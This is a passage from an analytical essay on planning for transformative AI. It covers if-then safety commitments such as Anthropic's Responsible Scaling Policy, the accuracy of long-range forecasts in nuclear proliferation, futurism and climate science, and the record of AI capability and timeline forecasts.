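Lazar thinks ethical planning for transformative AI is both possible and urgent if the answers are yes, and neither if they are no. Reasonable experts disagree, and he leans towards yes. This planning would produce something like standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at short notice once they knew more. It could also expose gaps in a company's plans. For example, a company might build a superintelligent system that is safe and does what it is told, but still weaken democracy because it never considered how citizens would keep control of it.

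Both questions require forecasts, though these are easier to make than a forecast of when AI will arrive. Judged by these questions, an early arrival is also easier to plan for than a late one, which reverses the usual worry about short timelines. If AI arrives in 2060 by some method that nobody has thought of, procedures written in the 2020s may be worthless. Planning could still be a robust choice, because it takes few resources and so little is lost if the plans turn out to be useless.

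The question about the world concerns the period when transformative AI is developed, not the decades after. A yes answer would therefore support plans for the transition, such as who may use the first systems and under what supervision, but not predictions about a society that AI has already transformed. For a government considering a slowdown, the horizon may include the two years of delay and the arrival of AI, but probably not the following century.

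### If a capability appears, then we act

A company or government can try to avoid forecasting dates by promising now what it will do if an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. People who expect different timelines can agree to the same promise, because those who expect that ability in 2060 don't think they will have to act on the promise soon.

The AI company Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left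 ASL-4 and beyond mostly undefined until it knew more.

The safety levels in the original policy also required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Part of this worked. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the need to comply pushed it to develop these safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. The same ideas influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

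The thresholds worked less well, and Anthropic found them much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

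In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards, but protecting its models against theft by hostile states is now a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if competitors didn't match it, and now starts with a lower one that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

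Anthropic says it made the change because the ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. According to Williams and Freund, it also argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. They report a further reason, that a company has an incentive not to admit it has reached a threshold when the consequences are severe.

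Break-even analysis helps explain why the safeguards held up across forecasts and the pause didn't. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a quick test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a one in three chance of being dangerous. Safeguards that break even at 10 percent, like the preparation in the opening example, are clearly worth having. A pause that costs 20 and prevents the whole loss of 50 breaks even at 40 percent, so the same test result doesn't justify it. If competitors would cause nine tenths of the loss anyway, the pause would prevent a loss of only 5, which is less than it costs, so no test result could justify it on these grounds.

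The last step depends on a forecast of what competitors would do, and if-then commitments were supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary. A company also has a financial interest in making this forecast. A pause might have changed what competitors did. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could have prompted others to act on the shared problem. They were still less concerned about the change than some critics, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

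The promise was never absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the revision, Anthropic could always change its policy, but it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself not to. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression, and that some people now trust its commitments less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

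Instead of the promise, Anthropic will publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The reports also cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund conclude that openness about the constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. A third party checks each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, but the policy requires independent review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

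One company's experience doesn't show that every conditional promise will fail. A government could put the same kind of rule into law, with a two-year slowdown as the response. The law would bind every developer in the country, so none would have to fear falling behind a domestic competitor, though they could still fall behind foreign ones. The law would also have to specify what happens when test results are ambiguous. Such results would trigger the slowdown if the developer had to show that its model is safe, but not if someone first had to show that the model is dangerous.

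## How accurate long-range forecasts have been outside AI

Gregory Lewis's defence of best guesses relies on forecasters who beat chance at predicting politics, but they mostly looked a year or so ahead. That is typical of research on forecasting. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament that Philip Tetlock helped to run, concerned the next one to six months. Researchers have checked far fewer forecasts made ten years or more in advance, and the accuracy of those forecasts varies widely by subject.

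### Scores and baselines

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability *f* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(f - x)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90 percent chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon within ten years. She scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. (Lewis's figures come from a version that adds the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 percent does best on average by reporting 70 percent, so the score gives her no reason to exaggerate.

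A score means little without a baseline, because some questions are much easier than others. If 12 countries out of 100 acquire nuclear weapons, someone who gives every country a probability of zero scores 0.12, which looks far better than 0.25 but requires no knowledge of any country. Someone who gives every country 12 percent scores about 0.106 and is perfectly calibrated, even though she rates Pakistan and Iceland as equally likely to acquire them. To show skill, a forecaster has to beat simple rules like these.

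### Nuclear weapons and borders

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. To give the forecasters a fair test, they chose things that change only occasionally. This excluded questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon.

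In 1988, 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, considered 21 possible nuclear powers. They estimated how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to test one, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters, including 11 specialists, did the same for a slightly different list. They also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, a subject in which nine of them specialised. The non-specialists were highly educated generalists. The table gives the forecasters' average Brier scores and those of two simple rules.

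| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Rule: base rate for every case | Rule: no change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
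| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was half that of the base-rate rule. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went on to test weapons and 9 percent to the others, while non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. When the specialists put a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists. Both groups beat the simple rules, but over 25 years they beat the base-rate rule only narrowly.

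The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. But it is still easy to beat, because it gives Sweden and Pakistan the same probability of change. The comparison with educated generalists is a harder test, and the only one whose results differ between the two subjects.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may be enough to predict which countries will build nuclear weapons: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions could stop it. The engineering is also well understood. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did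 so in 2006. Political science offers much less guidance on when a separatist movement will succeed.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's, so the specialists' success depends on perhaps two independent episodes. The forecasters worked quickly, and 65 percent of the probabilities they gave were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They have shown that some people can predict some things 25 years ahead, but not how many things can be predicted that far ahead.

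They also found that averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all over 25 years, and that forecasters tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period got longer. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance in five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, in 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10 percent or more gave a 25-year forecast below what this formula gives.

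The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within the next 25 years. The specialists' average was 11 percent and the non-specialists' was 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73. One run of history isn't enough to tell which group was closer to the true risk. Even with a 5 percent risk every year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28 percent. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at ordinary questions carries over to rare catastrophes.

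### Why the record is so thin

Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate past long-range forecasts were on behalf of Open Philanthropy, whose grants may take decades to show results. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another from the researchers behind one of them. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

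Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on what qualifies as a city, and the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

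Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50 percent confidence but overconfident if she claimed 90. Few studies included a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or an extension of the existing trend. Most exercises had no plan for checking the results, so accuracy may not have been the forecasters' main aim. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results.

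Muehlhauser also thinks people overstate Tetlock's earlier findings when they say that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Accuracy fell toward chance over that period, but by less than he had assumed. The earlier work contained almost no results beyond five years, and in March 2023 he added a note pointing readers to the 25-year results. Those forecasts avoid several of the problems he had complained about, because the questions were fairly precise and the answers were probabilities that researchers could compare with baselines. But they come from a few dozen people and cover two subjects, whereas he had hoped for a large and varied collection.

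### Predictions about technology

Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. To test this, he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to assess predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because they were famous for their science fiction rather than their accuracy, choosing them did not favour successful forecasters. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and hired contractors to help grade the predictions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column shows how much each hit rate could change depending on how ambiguous cases are graded.

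| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate, ignoring ambiguous | Hit rate if all ambiguous count as wrong, or as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% or 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% or 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% or 39% |

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The assumed date can determine a prediction's grade. For example, Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars", which was wrong for 1983 but would look better with a date forty years later.

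A hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions were. Arb's graders rated difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Among the predictions rated 4 or 5 that the graders could settle, Asimov got 48 percent right, Clarke got 58 percent, and Heinlein got one out of 17. But the graders judged difficulty decades later, and hindsight can make a prediction seem more or less surprising than it was. In 1964 Asimov predicted telephones with screens that would show the other person and display documents. Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. Gizmodo points out that dozens of people had predicted videophones in the 1950s and 1960s, and that Bell Labs was already working on them.

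People can disagree about whether a forecast was right. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, although a person orbited the Earth in 1961, and a reader of Karnofsky's post cited it as an example of how open to dispute the grades were. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade some of Asimov's predictions, and it gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten it could match. He had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so two independent graders might agree less often.

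Estimates of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy can differ widely. His supporters have often repeated a claim that 86 percent of his predictions came true. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, checked the list behind that claim and got 7 percent. According to Karnofsky, other graders found that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, but that among his 1999 predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

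It is easier to show that long-range forecasters were overconfident than to establish how often they were right. About 45 percent of the technology forecasts in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, came true. Muehlhauser (2016), who examined this record in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads the book as claiming 90 to 95 percent confidence. At 90 percent, its Brier score would be about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by giving every forecast a 50 percent chance. Karnofsky draws a more favourable lesson, that people can make interesting predictions with a 40 to 50 percent chance of coming true but often oversell them. Suppose a government measure is worth taking only if a forecast has at least a 60 percent chance of coming true. A government that trusted the confidence Muehlhauser attributes to the book would wrongly take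 the measure, but it would have waited if the forecast had been given a 45 percent chance.

### Climate projections

Climate scientists have a much better record, partly because their projections depend on physics. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with what happened afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Of the other seven, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

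Each projection combined a model of the climate with an assumption about emissions. Greenhouse gases and other pollutants change the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, a change that scientists call forcing. Over a few decades, warming is roughly proportional to forcing:

$$\Delta T \approx s\,\Delta F$$

The model supplies *s*, the warming per unit of forcing, which depends on the physics of the air and oceans. Future forcing, Δ*F*, depends mostly on what people burn, build and prohibit.

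Suppose a model predicts 0.9 degrees of warming from 1.5 units of forcing, and the world then gets 0.6 degrees from 1 unit. The temperature forecast was 50 percent too high, but the model's warming per unit of forcing, 0.6 degrees, was correct. Another model might predict exactly 0.6 degrees, but from only half a unit of forcing. Its temperature forecast would be correct even though it made the climate twice as sensitive as it really is. Comparing each model's warming per unit of forcing with the real figure shows which model had the right sensitivity.

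Hausfather and colleagues made this comparison and found that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. Forcing in the scenario rose 27 percent faster than it did in reality, mainly because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21 percent too high (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. The comparison can also identify forecasts that were right by luck, such as a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell that matched the observed temperatures well even though its warming per unit of forcing was too high.

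Some of the rise from 10 to 14 may come from an easier test, because estimates of past forcing are uncertain, and this widens the margin of error within which a projection counts as consistent. The average skill score was 0.69 by both methods, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below zero is worse than predicting no change. The early modellers also did better than they would have by extending the apparent trend, since scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. RealClimate (2019), a climate science website, concludes that today's models are probably right for mostly the right reasons.

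The same scientists were much worse at predicting human behaviour. Most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide, and some had it rising twice as fast as it did. Hausfather and colleagues don't blame the modellers for this, because emissions depend on behaviour, technology, economic growth and population. Many modellers avoided the problem by publishing several scenarios instead of predicting one. An official in 1988 could therefore learn roughly how much warming a given path of emissions would cause, but not which path the world would take.

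### What the better forecasts had in common

Slow change makes something easier to forecast, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Borders change slowly, and specialists could not predict them better than anyone else. Life expectancy also changes slowly, yet Kurzweil got it badly wrong. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual annual gain was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had assumed that the trend would accelerate, so he lost the main advantage of forecasting something slow.

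A stable mechanism seems to matter more. The physics of carbon dioxide doesn't change when a government changes, and every country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Forecasters could combine this knowledge with facts about the present to predict things about the next 25 years that a simple trend would have missed.

Frequent feedback probably also helps, though none of these studies tested it directly. Climate modellers can check their models against past decades, but this is a weaker test than prediction because they may have adjusted the models to fit those decades. Luu found that the more accurate technology forecasters knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from earlier mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied one big idea to everything. But he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, so they may not be representative.

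Some of AI's social effects are slow because institutions such as hospitals and courts take years to reorganise their work. For these effects, forecasters can use the decades that factories took to adapt to electricity as a rough guide. But forecasting the arrival of transformative AI means predicting that many slow trends will break. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old technology predictions, suggests that futurists have judged fairly well what would be possible, but have expected it too soon and shown little ability to predict its long-term social consequences.

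Nobody has found a counterpart of *s* that links what AI systems can do to wages, elections or wars. Any such link would depend on laws and habits that people may change in response to AI, so these effects are more like borders than global temperature. A forecaster can learn within a year or two whether she was right about how many companies use AI or how many young programmers have jobs, and improve her methods. She would have no such series of results to learn from for lock-in that lasts centuries or a catastrophe that happens once.

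## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests of ability. Their forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are harder to judge because it hasn't arrived yet. We can see only how much the estimates differ and how often people change them. Few people have made predictions about AI's effects on society that are precise enough to score.

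### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 superforecasters, who had a good record on questions that resolved within two years. The 172 questions ranged from the test scores of AI systems in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. Participants stopped updating their answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

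The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group of forecasters gave to results that AI systems later achieved. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
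| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were closely linked, because faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 if the superforecasters' probabilities were right, and one in 500 if the experts' were. Because they were linked, the four results may amount to a single surprise, and events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

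A high score can also exaggerate a system's abilities. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly filled in a missing answer option on MMLU questions 57 percent of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the test. Prior exposure to the questions can't easily explain the result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Both groups had thought that result the least likely of the four.

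The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps not because they had better judgement. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts in that field were further off. Those experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

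According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), superforecasters had already underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, and forecasters made the same mistake in a second contest the next year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI experts did even worse than the forecasters, which is the reverse of the tournament's result. The tendency to underestimate AI progress therefore looks more consistent than any ranking of the groups that made the forecasts.

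Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

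Extrapolating a trend in AI can produce large errors. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation, scores rose only from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 10 percent for 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85 percent on a harder version of the test.

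### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI agents attempt the same ones. Agents succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and the length at which they succeed half the time is their 50 percent time horizon. If the horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days it is

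$$H(t) = H_0 \, 2^{t/D}$$

In 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Starting from there, the forecast date for a horizon of one working week (40 hours) or one working year (2,000 hours) depends heavily on which doubling time is used.

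| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working week | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2027 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | January 2028 |

The shorter periods describe recent progress better, but they contain fewer models, so one or two unusual ones can change the result. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is close to the figure in the middle row.

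Extending METR's original seven-month doubling trend would have given a horizon of about seven and a half hours for the best system in March 2026. That would have been too low, since METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

That estimate is also at the limit of what METR can measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The earliest date in the table has already passed, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether any system met it. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. At a fixed doubling time, that would delay the dates in the table by only one or two months.

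Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show how useful the systems are. An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, and agents that do well on software tasks with clear instructions may do worse on work that depends on other people.

### Arrival dates

In a 2015 study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing.

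Forecasters can be consistent when they keep predicting a breakthrough the same number of years away, even if this looks like a way to avoid being proved wrong. Someone who sees a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough every year, and learns nothing new as the years pass, should always give an even chance of one within about 23 years. A stronger reason to doubt the experts' predictions is that they looked no different from anyone else's.

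More recent forecasters have changed their dates substantially, mostly to earlier ones. The table shows some of the changes that Sarma and colleagues describe. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 and published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| Forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
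|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI Impacts: full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus: AGI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Biological Anchors model | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (with newer data) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AGI | about 2027 (in early 2025) | about 2030 (in late 2025) |

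A forecaster who uses her evidence well can't predict which way she will next revise a probability, because if she expected to raise it tomorrow, she should raise it today. A single large revision is consistent with this, and AI researchers had good reason to reconsider between the two surveys, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But Metaculus users brought their date forward by 37 years over about six years, which suggests that they reacted too little to each piece of news.

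The wording of a question can change forecasts as much as news does. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are 69 years apart. This gap is hard to justify, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues read the question about labour as including economic deployment. The respondents may also have given inconsistent answers. Even for a single definition, rephrasing the question changes the estimate by 10 to 15 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey, found a much larger difference between Asian and North American respondents than between its own sample and another group of experts.

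The Biological Anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy, shows how a forecast can depend on one uncertain number. It estimates how much computation developers would need to train a system comparable to the human brain, and then projects when they could afford it. In a simplified version, suppose that they need *K* times as much computation as they can use today, and that the amount they can use grows by a factor *g* each year. The wait in years is

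$$t = \frac{\ln K}{\ln g}$$

The computation used to train the most advanced AI systems has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2010. If it keeps growing fivefold a year, underestimating the computation needed for transformative AI by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast about four years too early. If growth slows to 50 percent a year, the same error makes it 17 years too early. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity vary by factors this large.

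In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The panel was asked about AGI, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' medians together imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

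A month later, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in October 2032, about 18 years before the experts' date. Part of the gap arises because Metaculus's definition is easier to meet. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

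The panel's questions can also produce ambiguous answers. One asked what share of panelists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. A person who answers 25 percent for rapid progress may mean that it has a one in four chance of happening, or may be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after the blogger titotal pointed out that it had confused these two meanings.

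Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. By the end of that year he had moved his own date for AGI about three years later, so he no longer considered the scenario's pace the most likely. In the first quarter of 2026, he moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project uses this term for the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The dates moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

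Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Whether these forecasts are judged correct will depend partly on who decides what counts as Nobel-level performance.

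### Jobs, productivity, elections and biological misuse

People who predict AI's effects on society rarely give dates or probabilities, so nobody can score their predictions the way the institute scored the tournament. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar recalls that after capable language models appeared, some people predicted that machine-written content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. He contrasts this with a sober analysis of the many elections held in 2024. Shoshana Zuboff warned that technology companies would use targeted advertising to control people like puppets, but later research found that such advertising has at most modest effects. Lazar thinks Zuboff believed too much of what ad sellers said about their product. These criticisms are fair, though the 2024 elections tested only the AI systems that existed then.

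The evidence on productivity is better and includes an experiment that tested people's own judgement. METR gave experienced software developers randomly assigned tasks, allowing AI tools from early 2025 on some and not on others. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use the tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves them.

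Results also vary with the task. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks that suited the model, but did substantially worse on other tasks. To predict the effect on a whole firm, an economist would need to know how many of the firm's tasks suit the model and whether the staff can tell which ones do.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found minimal effects of AI on jobs in Danish labour market data up to early 2024. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still found no effect on productivity in national statistics. An unchanged total can hide losses in a small group, such as people looking for their first programming job. The Danish data also end before companies could give long tasks to AI agents.

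Some economists expect a "productivity J-curve", in which gains come late, as they did when factories electrified. On this hypothesis, we should see small effects in 2024 whether or not AI eventually transforms the economy, so the flat totals don't favor either side. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should therefore give a date by which the gains must appear for her forecast to be right.

Biological misuse is the hardest of these effects to check. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that models had broad knowledge relevant to national security but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. Anthropic's laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. As with nuclear war, a few years without an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

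There is good evidence that forecasters have underestimated what AI can do since 2021. The institute wrote the tournament's questions in advance and scored every one that resolved, and the users of METR's original trend made the same error. The evidence that forecasters overestimate AI's effects on society is much weaker, because critics chose the examples afterwards and people tend to remember warnings that failed. The surveys don't fit that pattern either, since AI researchers' forecast of full automation of labour in 2116 doesn't suggest that they exaggerate AI's effect on jobs in the 2020s.

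### Which signals RAND considers reliable

In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge how fast AI is advancing.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation for training | High | More computation may not be enough for greater ability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ, and accuracy on short questions may not carry over |
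| Continued scaling laws | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Predictions of a specific year | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will spread |

A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's performance and the computation and data that developers use to build it. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, and Sarma and colleagues say they don't measure how accurately the signal predicts dates. A high rating for computation means we can be confident that computation is growing, but AGI forecasts based on that growth could still be wrong.

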